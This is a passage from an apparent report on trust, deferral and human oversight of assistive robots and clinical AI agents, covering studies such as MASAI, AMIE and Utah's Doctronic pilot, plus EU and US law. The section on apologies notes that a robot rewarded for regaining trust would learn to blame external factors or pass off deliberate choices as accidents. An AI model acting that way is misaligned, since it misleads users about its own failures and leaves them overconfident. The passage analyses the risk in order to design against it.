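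The 2016 researchers concluded, in a passage quoted by The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?*, that robots in dangerous situations must either work perfectly or clearly indicate when they are malfunctioning. The participants who followed a "broken" robot make the second option look too weak. They may have assumed that somebody had repaired it, since it was lit up and giving directions again. A stricter requirement would stop the robot from giving instructions at all while a fault is unresolved:

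G (guidance fault detected → no directions until the repair passes a test)

For the tablets, the robot would have to say that its record is unreliable and ask the user to check the box or call a carer.

### What raises trust in a robot

*A Meta-Analysis of Factors Affecting Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Hancock, Billings and colleagues, 2011) combined 10 studies that reported correlations and 11 that compared groups. *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) lists effect sizes from their 2021 update, *Evolving Trust in Robots*. In the table, r is a correlation and d is the difference between two groups in standard deviations.

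| Factor | 2011, r | 2011, d | 2021, r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot's performance, such as reliability | 0.34 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| Robot's attributes, such as human likeness | 0.03 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| The person | 0.09 | −0.02 | 0.27 for ability, 0.22 for characteristics |

The 2011 values of d for performance and for the person each come from only two studies. The later figures suggest that the person matters more than the first analysis could detect. Performance is the strongest factor in both analyses, but a correlation of 0.60 leaves 64% of the variation in trust unexplained.

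Extreme differences in performance affect trust much more. In *Trust Dynamics and Verbal Assurances in Human Robot Physical Collaboration*, 32 people worked with a robot that loosened rusty screws. Average trust was 6.0 when the robot always succeeded and 2.69 when it always failed, a gap of roughly 2.7 standard deviations.

The meta-analyses mostly measure reported trust, so they conflict less than they seem to with Salem's experiment, where the robot's performance barely affected compliance. Hancock and colleagues note that nearly all their trust data came from people's own ratings, taken once after an interaction. Salem's participants also rated the robot lower when it performed badly, but they still did what it asked. In the maze study, reported trust correlated strongly (0.745) with the decision to use the robot, but participants were asked whether they had trusted the robot when making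 that same decision.

The figures for attributes strengthen the earlier objection to requiring high trust, because a developer can change a robot's face or voice without making it better at catching a falling person.

### Speed, distance and legible motion

A robot can avoid every collision and still frighten its user. Suppose its hand moves at 0.5 metres per second, reacts to an obstacle in 0.1 seconds and slows down at 2.5 metres per second squared. The hand travels 5 centimetres before braking and another 5 while braking, so it can stop in time even when it passes 15 centimetres from a person. The person doesn't know this and may jerk away, perhaps losing their balance. Designers therefore need separate limits on speed and distance for comfort, which they have to set by asking users and watching how they react.

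People want to know where a robot's hand is going. *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) defines a motion as legible if an observer can quickly and confidently infer its goal, and as predictable if it is the motion an observer would expect if they already knew the goal. Legible and predictable motions can require different paths to the same goal.

The definition assumes that observers expect robots to move efficiently. For a possible goal G, the probability an observer assigns after seeing part of the path is

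P(G | path so far) ∝ P(G) × exp(−cost so far − lowest cost from here to G) / exp(−lowest cost from start to G)

A path that would be a strange detour on the way to the cup therefore makes the cup an unlikely goal. For a motion that lasts T seconds, the legibility score is a weighted average of the probability assigned to the true goal G*:

legibility = ∫ P(G* | path up to t) (T − t) dt / ∫ (T − t) dt

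The weight T − t is largest at the start, so the score rewards motions that reveal the goal early.

In an invented example, a cup and a pill box stand 40 centimetres apart on a table. A robot's hand starts 60 centimetres back, midway between them, and reaches for the pill box. An observer initially considers the two objects equally likely goals, and treats a path as 2.7 times less likely for each extra 10 centimetres of length. If the hand goes straight to the pill box, the observer is 75% sure of the goal when the hand is halfway to the table. If the hand first swings out until it is directly in front of the pill box, the observer is 88% sure at that point. The second path is only about 3 centimetres longer.

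It also takes the hand up to 10 centimetres further to one side, which could be where the user is sitting. Legibility and clearance can therefore conflict, and a specification should state both:

Clearance: G (distance to the person ≥ d)

Legibility: G (reach starts → F≤1s P(G* | path so far) ≥ 0.8)

The legibility formula, like the earlier requirement on a driver's trust, concerns only the robot's own estimate. Testers should therefore stop the motion after one second and ask users what the robot is reaching for. Users who can't see the arm need a spoken announcement instead.

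### Apologies, explanations and promises

Robots will sometimes fail, and researchers have tested what a robot can say afterwards to regain trust. *Study finds robots struggle to repair broken human trust* (Hindi, 2025) reports a meta-analysis by Connor Esterwood and Lionel Robert of 22 such studies with 3,763 participants. Apologies and explanations worked best. The overall effect was statistically significant, but Esterwood described it as too small to matter in practice. In an earlier experiment by the same pair, covered by the World Economic Forum (2023), no strategy fully restored trust after three mistakes.

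A more recent experiment by Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal (2026), *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)*, found clearer benefits. In it, 54 people solved six puzzles with a robot arm that failed in three of them by freezing for 15 seconds, putting a piece in the wrong place, or carrying on without having picked up a piece. Average trust fell from 6.66 out of 7 before any failure to 5.69 after the first one.

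After each failure, the robot did one of three things. It carried on as if nothing had happened; it apologised, said that something might have gone wrong and left any repair to the person; or it apologised, explained the error and fixed anything that needed fixing. When the robot had misplaced or dropped a piece, both kinds of apology led to significantly higher trust than carrying on in silence. After a freeze, trust did not differ significantly between the three responses.

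The vague apology did not differ significantly from the full explanation with a correction (p = 0.49 for misplaced pieces and 0.15 for failed grasps). The experiment may have been too small to detect a difference, but people clearly gave the robot considerable credit for an apology that left them to do the work. The robot that gave the full explanation hadn't fixed the underlying fault either, since it failed again in later puzzles.

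People can also prefer a robot that performs worse. Robohub's *People favour expressive communicative robots over efficient and effective ones* describes a kitchen assistant that apologised and looked sad after a mistake. Most users preferred it, although it took 50% longer and made more errors than another version.

*Robot Broken Promise?* found that a robot's broken promise reduced trust significantly compared with a general apology. The content of an explanation also matters. In a navigation experiment in *When Robots Say No* (2025), blaming external factors restored trust best. In *Trust violations due to error or choice* (2025), a partner led people into a hazard and then explained either that it had failed to detect the threat or that it had knowingly chosen the fastest route. The first explanation repaired every measured aspect of trustworthiness, while the second repaired only perceived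 ability. A robot rewarded for regaining trust would therefore learn to blame something else or to describe its deliberate choices as accidents.

Even an honest apology can do harm if it restores trust that the user was right to lose. Suppose the walking robot steadies its user successfully 75% of the time, but the user expects 95%. After a stumble, the user's expectation falls to 80%, which is closer to the true rate. A well-designed apology brings it back to 95%, although the robot is no more reliable than before, and the user is more likely to try the stairs. A specification should treat an apology that undoes justified caution as a defect.

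A requirement could allow apologies but tie any reassurance to evidence:

G (robot says a fault is fixed → repair has passed its test)

G (fault remains → robot states which task it affects before offering that task)

These rules still allow a robot to rebuild trust that has fallen too low, for example by reporting its record after one failure in a thousand lifts.

### Dressing, feeding and handing over objects

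In care tasks, the robot often has to touch the person or hold something they need, so "stop" and "keep your distance" aren't adequate safety rules, and what counts as stopping depends on the task.

| Task | Force | Timing and consent | Safe response to "stop" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dressing | Limit the pull of the garment as well as contact with the arm | Wait until the user offers the arm, and ask again before covering the face | Halt, then slacken the fabric |
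| Feeding | Limit pressure on the lips and teeth | Approach only when the user is ready, and never while they are coughing or swallowing | Withdraw slowly along the path the utensil came in by |
| Handover | Match the grip to the object's weight | Let go only when the user is holding it | Keep hold of the object |

A clinician who knows the user should set the robot's force limits, because a pull that a healthy forearm tolerates could tear fragile skin. The limits should also cover how long a pull lasts, since even a light pull on a stiff shoulder can hurt after a while. Consent has to be specific and easy to withdraw. A user who agrees to be helped into a cardigan has not agreed to have the robot straighten their arm, and someone who can't speak clearly needs a button or a gesture that stops the robot at once.

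Handover shows why timing needs both a safety and a liveness property. With numbers that a designer would have to test, the requirements might be:

G (robot releases → user has carried 90% of the weight for 0.2 s)

G (user carries 90% of the weight for 0.2 s → F≤0.5s robot releases)

Without the first, the robot may drop a cup of hot tea. Without the second, it may hold on while an unsteady user pulls.

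*One Policy to Dress Them All* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2023) tested a robot that pulls sleeves onto people's arms. In 510 trials with 17 participants, who kept the arm still, the sleeve covered 86% of the arm's length on average. That is impressive across different garments and poses, but an average makes a poor requirement. It could mean that every sleeve stopped just short of the shoulder, or that most reached it and about one in five caught near the wrist. The second case is much worse for someone who can't free their own hand. A specification should limit how often the garment gets stuck, and cover people who can't keep still.

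### Fluent robots and hidden operators

Language models let a robot hold a conversation, which makes it easier to instruct, but users can't reliably judge its physical skill from how it talks. *Understanding Large-Language Model (LLM)-powered Human-Robot Interaction* (Kim, Lee and Mutlu, 2024) compared a robot that used such a model with text and voice assistants in a study of 32 people. The robot's body led them to expect more sophisticated non-verbal cues. The robot did well at building a connection and at deliberation, but it did worse at logical communication and could make people anxious.

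Responsive behaviour also raises trust. In *Trust in Autonomous Human–Robot Collaboration* (2026), which analysed 24 people, those who worked with a responsive robot scored about 16 points higher on one trust questionnaire and 14 on another. This added trust is useful if it helps the robot understand its user better, but dangerous if the user concludes from the robot's conversational skill that it can also lift well.

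Newer language models will hold better conversations, which could widen the gap between how well a robot talks and what it can physically do, unless the hardware improves as quickly. When a user asks "Will you catch me if I fall?", the robot should answer from a record of its tested abilities, because a language model may produce a reassuring sentence without any evidence that the robot's arm can catch them. Testers can ask users to predict whether the robot will succeed at each of ten tasks, then compare the predictions with the results.

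Users may also be wrong about whether a robot or a person is in control. When the company 1X opened orders for its home robot NEO in October 2025, it planned to have remote human operators guide the robot, with the owner's permission, through chores it couldn't yet do alone. Researchers have long used hidden operators in experiments. A concealed researcher controlled the evacuation robot. Tabatabaei and colleagues told participants that their robot was autonomous, while an experimenter monitored and controlled it from the next room, though it needed little input. Neither experiment measured whether participants could tell, but both depended on them believing that the robot was acting on its own.

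Showing users when a robot has an operator matters for calibrating their expectations as well as for privacy. Suppose a robot succeeds at a task 98% of the time with an operator and 70% without one, and half of its attempts have an operator. A user who can't tell which attempts have an operator sees it succeed 84% of the time, so they will expect too much of it at night, when no operator is on duty, and too little during the day. A visible signal lets them learn the two rates separately.

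The specification should therefore require a signal whenever an operator can see through the cameras or move the robot:

G (operator has access → signal on ∧ user has consented)

The signal that a person is controlling the robot has to work for whoever is in the room, who may not be the owner who gave permission through an app. A coloured light may mean nothing to someone with poor eyesight or dementia, so the operator may have to introduce themselves by voice. Testers should ask users during ordinary tasks whether a person is controlling the robot, and count how often the users are right.

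## Deciding when the agent acts and when the human does

A home robot with a remote operator needs a rule for when the operator takes over, and a diagnostic program needs a rule for which scans a clinician has to read. Deferral means the agent passes a case or an action to the human. It can make the two perform better together than either would alone, but only if the agent defers the right cases and the human handles them as well as the designer expected.

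### When to pass on a case

If all errors are equally bad, the agent should keep a case x when

p_A(x) ≥ p_H(x) − c

Here p_A and p_H are the chances that the agent and the human get the case right, and c is the smallest gain in accuracy that would justify using the human's time.

In an invented example, a program and a radiologist read 1,000 scans, of which 700 are easy and 300 are hard.

| Who reads | Easy scans right | Hard scans right | Total right |
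|---|---|---|---|
| Program alone | 686 (98%) | 240 (80%) | 926 |
| Radiologist alone | 658 (94%) | 264 (88%) | 922 |
| Program defers the hard scans | 686 (98%) | 264 (88%) | 950 |
| The same, but the radiologist does worse on deferred scans | 686 (98%) | 234 (78%) | 920 |

Deferring a hard scan to the radiologist raises the chance of a right answer by eight percentage points, so she reads 12 or 13 hard scans for each additional right answer. If the hospital values the time she spends on one scan at more than 0.08 of a right answer (c > 0.08), the program should read every scan itself.

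In the last row, deferral does worse than either reader alone. A radiologist's accuracy could fall this much because reading hard scans one after another is tiring, or because she no longer sees enough ordinary scans to compare them with. Deskilling could have the same effect. Deferral beats the program only if her accuracy on the deferred scans stays above 80%, so a hospital should measure that accuracy with the scans arriving in the order and at the pace the program sends them.

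Mistakes in sorting matter less here. If the program misjudged the difficulty of one scan in ten in each group, the total would drop only from 950 to 945. An improvement in the program can make an old rule harmful. If a new version read 90% of the hard scans correctly, it would get 956 right on its own, and continuing to defer the hard scans would lower the total to 950. The supplier should therefore re-estimate the rule with every release.

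### Learning the rule from past cases

A program usually knows something about its own chance of being right, but not about the clinician's. Learning to defer supplies the second estimate by training on cases that include both the correct answer and the answer a person gave. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026) traces the approach to Madras and colleagues, who in 2018 presented deferral as a way to improve the accuracy and fairness of human and AI together. In 2020, Mozannar and Sontag formulated it as training two parts jointly: a predictor, which answers, and a rejector, which decides whether to pass the case on. Training aims to minimise

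kept cases the program gets wrong + deferred cases the human gets wrong

Joint training helps because the predictor's errors on deferred cases don't count, so it can specialise in the cases it doesn't defer. Later researchers worked on learning from less data and on better estimates of how likely the human is to be right.

CoDoC (Complementarity Driven Deferral to Clinical Workflow), which Dvijotham and colleagues published in *Nature Medicine* in 2023, applied this idea to medical images. It uses an existing diagnostic program's confidence score to determine whether to accept the program's reading or hand the case to a clinician. According to *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), CoDoC improved specificity, the share of healthy people correctly cleared, in tests on breast cancer and tuberculosis. It also needed fewer human readings than workflows in which one or two people read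 every image.

The tests used historical cases, so they could not show whether clinicians would read cases as well if they saw only those the program deferred to them. A confidence score can also be misleading. The chest X-ray models that relied on the style of markers could have been confident for the wrong reason, in which case a rule based on their scores would have let the program decide some of the cases that most needed a clinician.

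*Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration* describes a more recent system by Strong and colleagues, in which a language model passes uncertain cases to a person along with the main reasons for and against a diagnosis. Seeing these reasons could save the person time, but it also exposes them to the model's view before they have formed their own. The mammography experiments described earlier show this risk.

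In *L2D-Clinical* (2026), a small text classifier defers to a large language model, rather than to a person, on some clinical notes. On a task about adverse drug events, the language model was much weaker overall, with an F1 score of 0.765 against the classifier's 0.911 (F1 combines missed cases and false alarms, and 1 is perfect). Deferring to it still improved the result because it was right on some notes the classifier got wrong. On a second task, the language model was stronger, at 0.967 against 0.887. The classifier deferred 16.8% of cases, and the combination scored 0.980, better than either alone. By the same reasoning, clinicians can be worth consulting even if a program outperforms them on average, provided somebody can identify the cases where they do better.

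### One radiologist or two

In the Swedish MASAI trial, an AI risk score determined whether one or two radiologists read each mammogram, and the AI also marked suspicious findings, according to Lund University. Researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to this method or to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each scan.

ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026) reports that earlier analyses found 44% less screen-reading work and 29% more detected cancers. The 44% reduction implies that nearly nine in ten scans were each read by only one radiologist.

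The trial's main outcome was interval cancers, because finding more cancers doesn't show that screening misses fewer of the dangerous ones. Doctors diagnose interval cancers between two screening rounds or within two years of the last round. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) reports the completed trial's results.

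| | AI-supported screening | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The ratio of the two interval cancer rates was 0.88, with a 95% interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers had decided in advance to accept an increase of up to 20%, and the upper limit is just inside that margin. The trial therefore supports the claim that AI-supported screening is not much worse on this outcome and takes far less work. It doesn't establish a 12% reduction in interval cancers, since the difference could easily be due to chance. The AI group also had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89), but the researchers reported that comparison only descriptively.

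The difference in sensitivity was statistically significant, but its benefit to patients is uncertain. The published rates imply that screening found about 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it, an increase of 1.4, while interval cancers fell by only 0.2. Random assignment should have given both groups similar numbers of cancers, so most of the additional ones would probably not have been detected within two years without AI. Finding them early may save lives, but some might never have caused harm. Later screening rounds would help distinguish between these cases.

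The trial also can't separate the effects of two changes, because the AI both chose the number of readers and marked the images. A hospital that adopted the triage without the marks, or used a different program, would be using a system the trial didn't test.

### Steering together

Deferral gives each case to one party, but a person in a robotic wheelchair and the chair's software may both be steering at once. In this shared control, the robot first estimates where the person wants to go. It can use the earlier calculation for legible motion with the roles reversed, so that the robot infers the goal from the person's joystick movements. The robot then blends its own command with the person's:

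u = (1 − a)u_human + a u_robot

The parameter a divides control between the person and the robot, from full human control at a = 0 to full robot control at a = 1. A designer can make a increase as the robot becomes more certain of the goal.

Blending can produce a dangerous command from two safe ones. Imagine that a pillar stands directly ahead of the wheelchair. The user steers 30 degrees to the left of it and the robot 30 degrees to the right. Either would pass safely, but with a = 0.5 the angles cancel out and the chair drives into the pillar. An average of safe commands is certain to be safe only if every command between them is safe too, and an obstacle creates a gap. Checking the robot's planner is therefore not enough. The specification has to cover the command that reaches the motors:

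G (blended command is safe)

One way to satisfy this is to replace an unsafe blend with the safe command closest to what the user asked for. This keeps the chair from hitting the pillar without overriding the user more than necessary. It can't correct a wrong guess about the goal, though, so a robot can meet the requirement and still steer someone safely into the bedroom when they wanted the bathroom.

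Faster help can also feel like a loss of control. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* (Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell, 2015) compared two kinds of assistance for people guiding a robot arm. One predicted the user's goal and then blended its commands with the user's. The other chose actions that would help across all the goals the user might have, so it could start helping before the goal was clear. With the second kind, people finished more quickly and gave less input, but their ratings were mixed because they had to give up some control for the speed. If completion time were the only requirement, this system would be chosen for everyone. Letting each user set the highest permitted value of a would accommodate their different preferences.

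### Helping too much

In rehabilitation, a robot can also take too much control, even if the patient likes it. A patient who can carry 80% of their weight practises with only 50% if the robot carries the rest. Kress-Gazit and colleagues point out that a model of the robot's and the person's physical state usually can't express a requirement against over-assistance, because the right amount of help depends on the patient's ability. Too little help is also a failure, since it can frustrate people until they disengage.

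A requirement can set limits on both sides. Let s be the share of body weight the robot carries, and s_min the smallest share that keeps the risk of a fall below an agreed limit:

G (s_min ≤ s ≤ s_min + δ)

The lower limit prevents the patient from falling, and the upper limit keeps the robot from giving so much support that it undermines the therapy. With s_min = 0.2 and δ = 0.05, the robot that carries half the patient's weight prevents falls but exceeds the upper limit on every step.

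Since s_min changes as the patient recovers, the robot also needs the occasional reductions in support suggested earlier. The specification can make them a liveness property, for instance by requiring a test at least once a week, with a therapist present or the patient in a harness:

G F≤7 days (test of lower support)

A clinician should set δ, because a patient in pain or with fragile bones may need a wider margin than one who is almost able to walk unaided.

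### When the agent doesn't know what the person wants

Both blending and limits on support assume that someone has stated the goal or that the robot can choose it from a short list. An assistance game drops this assumption. It is a model in which the person and the robot receive the same reward, but only the person knows what it depends on. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced it in 2016 as cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. The reward is

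R(s, a_H, a_R; θ)

where s is the situation, a_H and a_R are the actions of the human and the robot, and θ represents the person's preferences. As in the trust models described earlier, the robot can't observe θ, so it keeps a probability for each possibility and updates it from what the person does.

In an invented example, someone is struggling to get out of a chair. The robot estimates a 60% chance that they want help, in which case helping gains 10 points, and a 40% chance that they want to manage alone, in which case helping loses 10. Asking loses 1 point because it interrupts them.

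| Robot's choice | Expected reward |
|---|---|
| Help at once | 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 |
| Do nothing | 0 |
| Ask, then do what the person says | 0.6 × 10 − 1 = 5 |

A robot with the fixed goal "get the person standing" would value help at 10 points every time and would never ask. If the person pushed its arm away, it would treat the push as an obstacle. In an assistance game, the push is evidence about θ, so the robot has a reason to stop.

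The advantage of asking depends on the robot's uncertainty and the quality of the answer. If the person gives the wrong answer with probability e, asking is worth 5 − 10e, so above a 30% error rate the robot does better in this model by helping without asking. Someone confused after a fall could answer wrongly more often than that. A robot that is 95% sure the person wants help also won't ask, because helping at once is worth 9 points and asking is worth 8.5. If the 95% comes from a poor model of the person, the robot skips the safeguard because of unjustified confidence. The specification should therefore require consent for intimate or irreversible actions, however sure the robot is.

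Preferences can also conflict over time. A patient may want to be lifted today and also want to walk alone by spring. A robot that infers θ only from today's requests will keep lifting the patient, so the patient and therapist need a way to state the longer-term goal directly.

### Physicians who review afterwards

In a clinic, an agent can do much of its work before a physician looks at the case. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett et al., 2025) tests this with a version of AMIE, Google's conversational system for diagnosis. The agent interviews the patient by text, but only a physician may approve individual medical advice, which the paper defines as a diagnosis or a recommendation about that patient's care, such as a test or a drug.

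A second model screens each message for such advice and can rewrite it up to three times before the patient sees it. The system then drafts a clinical note and a message to the patient. A physician reads both later, edits them, and either sends the message or arranges a follow-up.

The researchers compared this guardrailed AMIE with clinicians working under the same restrictions, in 60 scenarios with patient actors.

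| | Guardrailed AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Early-career physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews without individual advice | 90.0% | 91.7% | 71.7% |
| First diagnosis correct, by an automatic rating | 81.7% | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| Reviewing physician accepted the message, with or without edits | 93.3% | 93.3% | 80.0% |
| Reviewing physician's edits improved the diagnosis | 6.7% | 16.7% | 20.0% |

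The clinicians had little reason to be good at interviewing by text without giving advice, and Vedadi and colleagues say the study probably underestimates them. Overseeing the agent took about 40% less physician time than a full consultation by text took in an earlier study.

Whatever oversight the law requires, physician review should also improve decisions, and here it often didn't. The physicians' edits improved AMIE's diagnoses in four of the 60 cases and made them worse in 13. Independent evaluators judged the reviewing physicians' decisions favourably in only half of AMIE's cases, and most often criticised the edits. A test of such a system should therefore compare the draft with the approved version, because physicians who approved drafts without reading them would also produce a high acceptance rate.

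AMIE also gave individual advice in six of the 60 interviews, despite the screening. Physicians could not have stopped it, because their review came later. The restriction is written as a rule, but the system followed it in 90% of interviews, so a specification should state it as a 90% success rate.

Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) then tested AMIE with real patients, under closer supervision, in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*. At a Boston clinic, 100 adults talked to AMIE by text up to five days before an urgent care appointment. This version could suggest possible diagnoses to discuss at the visit. A physician watched every conversation live, could stop it for reasons such as a risk of harm or severe distress, and corrected any errors with the patient afterwards.

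None of the supervisors had to stop a conversation. Zero stops in 100 patients is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, and the clinic had excluded emergencies, pregnant patients and mental health complaints. AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final one in 90% of cases. Blinded evaluators found AMIE's and the clinicians' diagnoses similar in quality, but found the clinicians' plans more practical and cost-effective. The clinicians had received AMIE's transcript and list before the visit, so the comparison doesn't show how they would have done without them. Live supervision also takes up physician time that delayed review is meant to save.

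Google still calls AMIE a research system, and it is not yet in ordinary use. *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care* (Schaekermann and Chen, 2026) announced a larger trial with the US telehealth company Included Health, and Google Research's *Advancing AMIE towards expert-level audio-visual clinical consultations* describes the trial as ongoing.

### Renewing prescriptions

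Utah has allowed a company, Doctronic, to test an agent that could eventually renew prescriptions before a physician reviews them. The chatbot checks the patient's identity and existing prescription, then asks about side effects, other medicines and changes in health. It either approves a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the request to a physician.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) limits the agent to a list of 192 drugs. New prescriptions, changes of treatment and controlled substances stay with humans, as do complex or contradictory cases. Patients and pharmacists can ask for a physician at any time. Review becomes lighter in three phases:

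| Phase | Patients | Physician review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every decision, before a renewal goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards |
| 3 | All later patients | A monthly sample of 5% to 10% of renewals |

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the pilot was still in phase 1 about seven months after its January 2026 launch. The article describes phase 2 as a check on only 10% of cases, which would leave about 900 of the 1,000 patients' renewals unreviewed.

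Fierce Healthcare also reports that in the first five months, the agent recommended renewal for 72% of requests, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first physician wanted more information, a second one reviewed the case. At least one of the two found renewal appropriate for 97% of the recommendations. Because the second physician saw only the disputed cases, this procedure could raise the agreement rate but never lower it. Per 1,000 requests, the first physician would have questioned about 65 renewals, and the second would have found about 43 of those appropriate.

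The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, and they were judging the agent's recommendations, which is easier than reaching the same decisions independently. Utah has since begun an independent review. A stronger test would have outside physicians decide a sample of requests without seeing the agent's recommendations.

Physicians considered the agent overly cautious in 31% of the cases where it did not approve a request, and a Doctronic founder told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more. The deferral rule gives a reason to be careful about that. If missing a dangerous change in someone's health is 1,000 times as bad as an unnecessary review, the agent should send a request to a human whenever the chance of such a change is more than one in 1,000. Nearly all requests near that threshold will turn out to be safe, so a large share of "overly cautious"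 referrals can be a sign that the threshold is right.

In April 2026, 11 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the pilot's immediate suspension. They argued that every refill requires a fresh clinical judgement, and objected that they had learned of the pilot only after it began. The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) points out that a physician still approves every renewal in phase 1. That answers the objection about clinical judgement for phase 1, but not for the later phases.

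In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), the board's chair gave the more specific example of blood thinners, which are on the list and become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer. The state has since removed several drugs from the list, including one for irregular heartbeats. In Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, Michelle Mello of Stanford criticises the company's terms of service for disclaiming liability and notes that patients who skip the visit also miss preventive care. But according to Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, she considers most of the listed drugs low risk and worries more that such programs will expand quickly.

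That expansion has begun with Utah's approval of a second company, Legion Health, to renew some psychiatric medicines. The Utah Department of Commerce requires Legion's agent to refer patients to a clinician if they show signs of suicidality, mania, pregnancy or severe side effects. Physicians must agree with more than 98% of the agent's first 250 decisions and more than 99% of the next 1,000. Doctronic's agreement includes the same kind of benchmark but gives no figure. Its agreement rates of 91% and 97% would both fall short of Legion's first threshold, although the two programs cover different drugs and may count agreement differently.

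Physicians' agreement with the agent is also weak evidence about rare harm. About three months in, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page reported no serious safety incidents and no robust evidence of benefit yet. Even if none of the 250 patients in phase 1 comes to serious harm, the true rate could be as high as 1.2%. After 1,250 patients without serious harm, it could still be as high as 0.24%, or 240 in every 100,000. A monthly sample of 5% to 10% would find few of those cases, and only after the prescription had gone out. The state would need to track patients' health through pharmacy and hospital records, as well as ask whether physicians agree.

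The comparison should include what happens without the agent. According to Doctronic's proposal, clinicians often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient, and all but five of Utah's counties have a shortage of primary care physicians in at least some areas. The agent may remove a useful check for patients who would otherwise see a doctor, but it may be the safer choice for those who would otherwise run out of blood pressure tablets. A trial that recorded missed doses and hospital visits in both groups could show where each effect is larger, and the state could use the results to set the drug list and the level of review.

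## What law and standards require

Utah negotiated its terms with one company at a time, but most developers of assisting agents must meet general rules. Those rules rely heavily on a person who supervises the agent.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act reserves its main requirements for systems it classes as high-risk. In the current text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The people who oversee it must be able to:

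- understand its abilities and limits, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias, "the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on its output
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse that output
- stop the system so that it halts in a safe state.

For the home robot, the words "safe state" matter, because an immediate stop isn't always safe.

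The clause on automation bias is weaker than it looks, because Article 14 sets no limit on how often clinicians may accept a wrong answer, and a provider might argue that a warning on the screen keeps them "aware". The legal scholars Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) doubt that the duty can be enforced easily. They argue that the Act focuses on providers and neglects other causes of the bias, such as the work setting, and ask whether the law should regulate the bias itself rather than awareness of it. They also want the technical standards that support the Act to draw on research into how people use AI.

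A hospital that uses a high-risk program is a "deployer" and must assign oversight to competent, trained people. A separate AI literacy duty covers staff generally, but since July 2026 it has not required employers to guarantee any individual's level of knowledge. The Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use a system privately, so if a resident buys the robot for their home, nobody has a legal duty to appoint a competent overseer, and the safeguards have to be in the robot itself.

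### Which systems, and from when

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk rules and changed how they apply to machines.

| System | Does Article 14 apply? | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic program or rehabilitation robot that needs outside assessment as a medical device | Yes, directly | 2 August 2028 |
| Home robot that counts as machinery and would be high-risk | No, but machinery law must gain matching requirements | Due by 2 August 2028 |
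| Stand-alone system on the Act's own list, such as emotion recognition | Yes, directly | 2 December 2027 |
| Medical device whose maker may certify it without outside assessment | Often not | None |

Most AI-enabled medical devices fall in the first row, according to Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*. The third row could cover a care robot that infers distress from a user's face or voice, although the Act's recitals exclude physical states such as pain and fatigue.

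For machinery, the European Commission still has to write the new requirements. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* explains that manufacturers should not need a second conformity assessment, but that the practical effect depends on what the Commission writes. A developer designing a home robot now therefore knows the deadline but cannot yet know exactly what requirements the robot will have to meet.

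The amendment also narrows the term "safety component" to exclude functions that only assist the user or add convenience, unless their failure would endanger health and safety. A robot's fall alarm is clearly a safety component, and its small talk clearly isn't. A medication reminder could be either, because the danger depends on whether the user would remember the tablets without it. For such a reminder, the human model affects the robot's legal class as well as its guarantee.

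A company that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a model before the relevant date can keep selling that model without meeting the high-risk rules until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. The exemption keeps hospitals from suddenly losing a working program, but it also gives suppliers a reason to postpone improvements.

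These arrangements may change again. Simmons & Simmons' *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation* describes a pending proposal to take medical devices out of the Act's direct high-risk rules, as the EU has already done for machinery. *Artificial intelligence*, a statement from Team-NB, the association of bodies that assess medical devices, notes that such a move would have transferred the requirements into device law rather than removed them.

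### When advice to a clinician is a medical device

US law starts from a different question: is the software a medical device at all? Congress excluded some decision support in 2016, provided that it meets four criteria. As Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) and Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) set them out, the software must:

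1. not acquire, process or analyse a medical image or a signal from a diagnostic device
2. display, analyse or print medical information
3. support or provide recommendations to a healthcare professional
4. enable that professional to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that they don't rely primarily on it.

A program that reads scans fails the first criterion, so it is a device no matter how well it explains its output. A program that searches patient records and medical texts may be excluded from regulation. A home robot that advises its user about medication doesn't qualify for this exclusion, because the user is not a healthcare professional.

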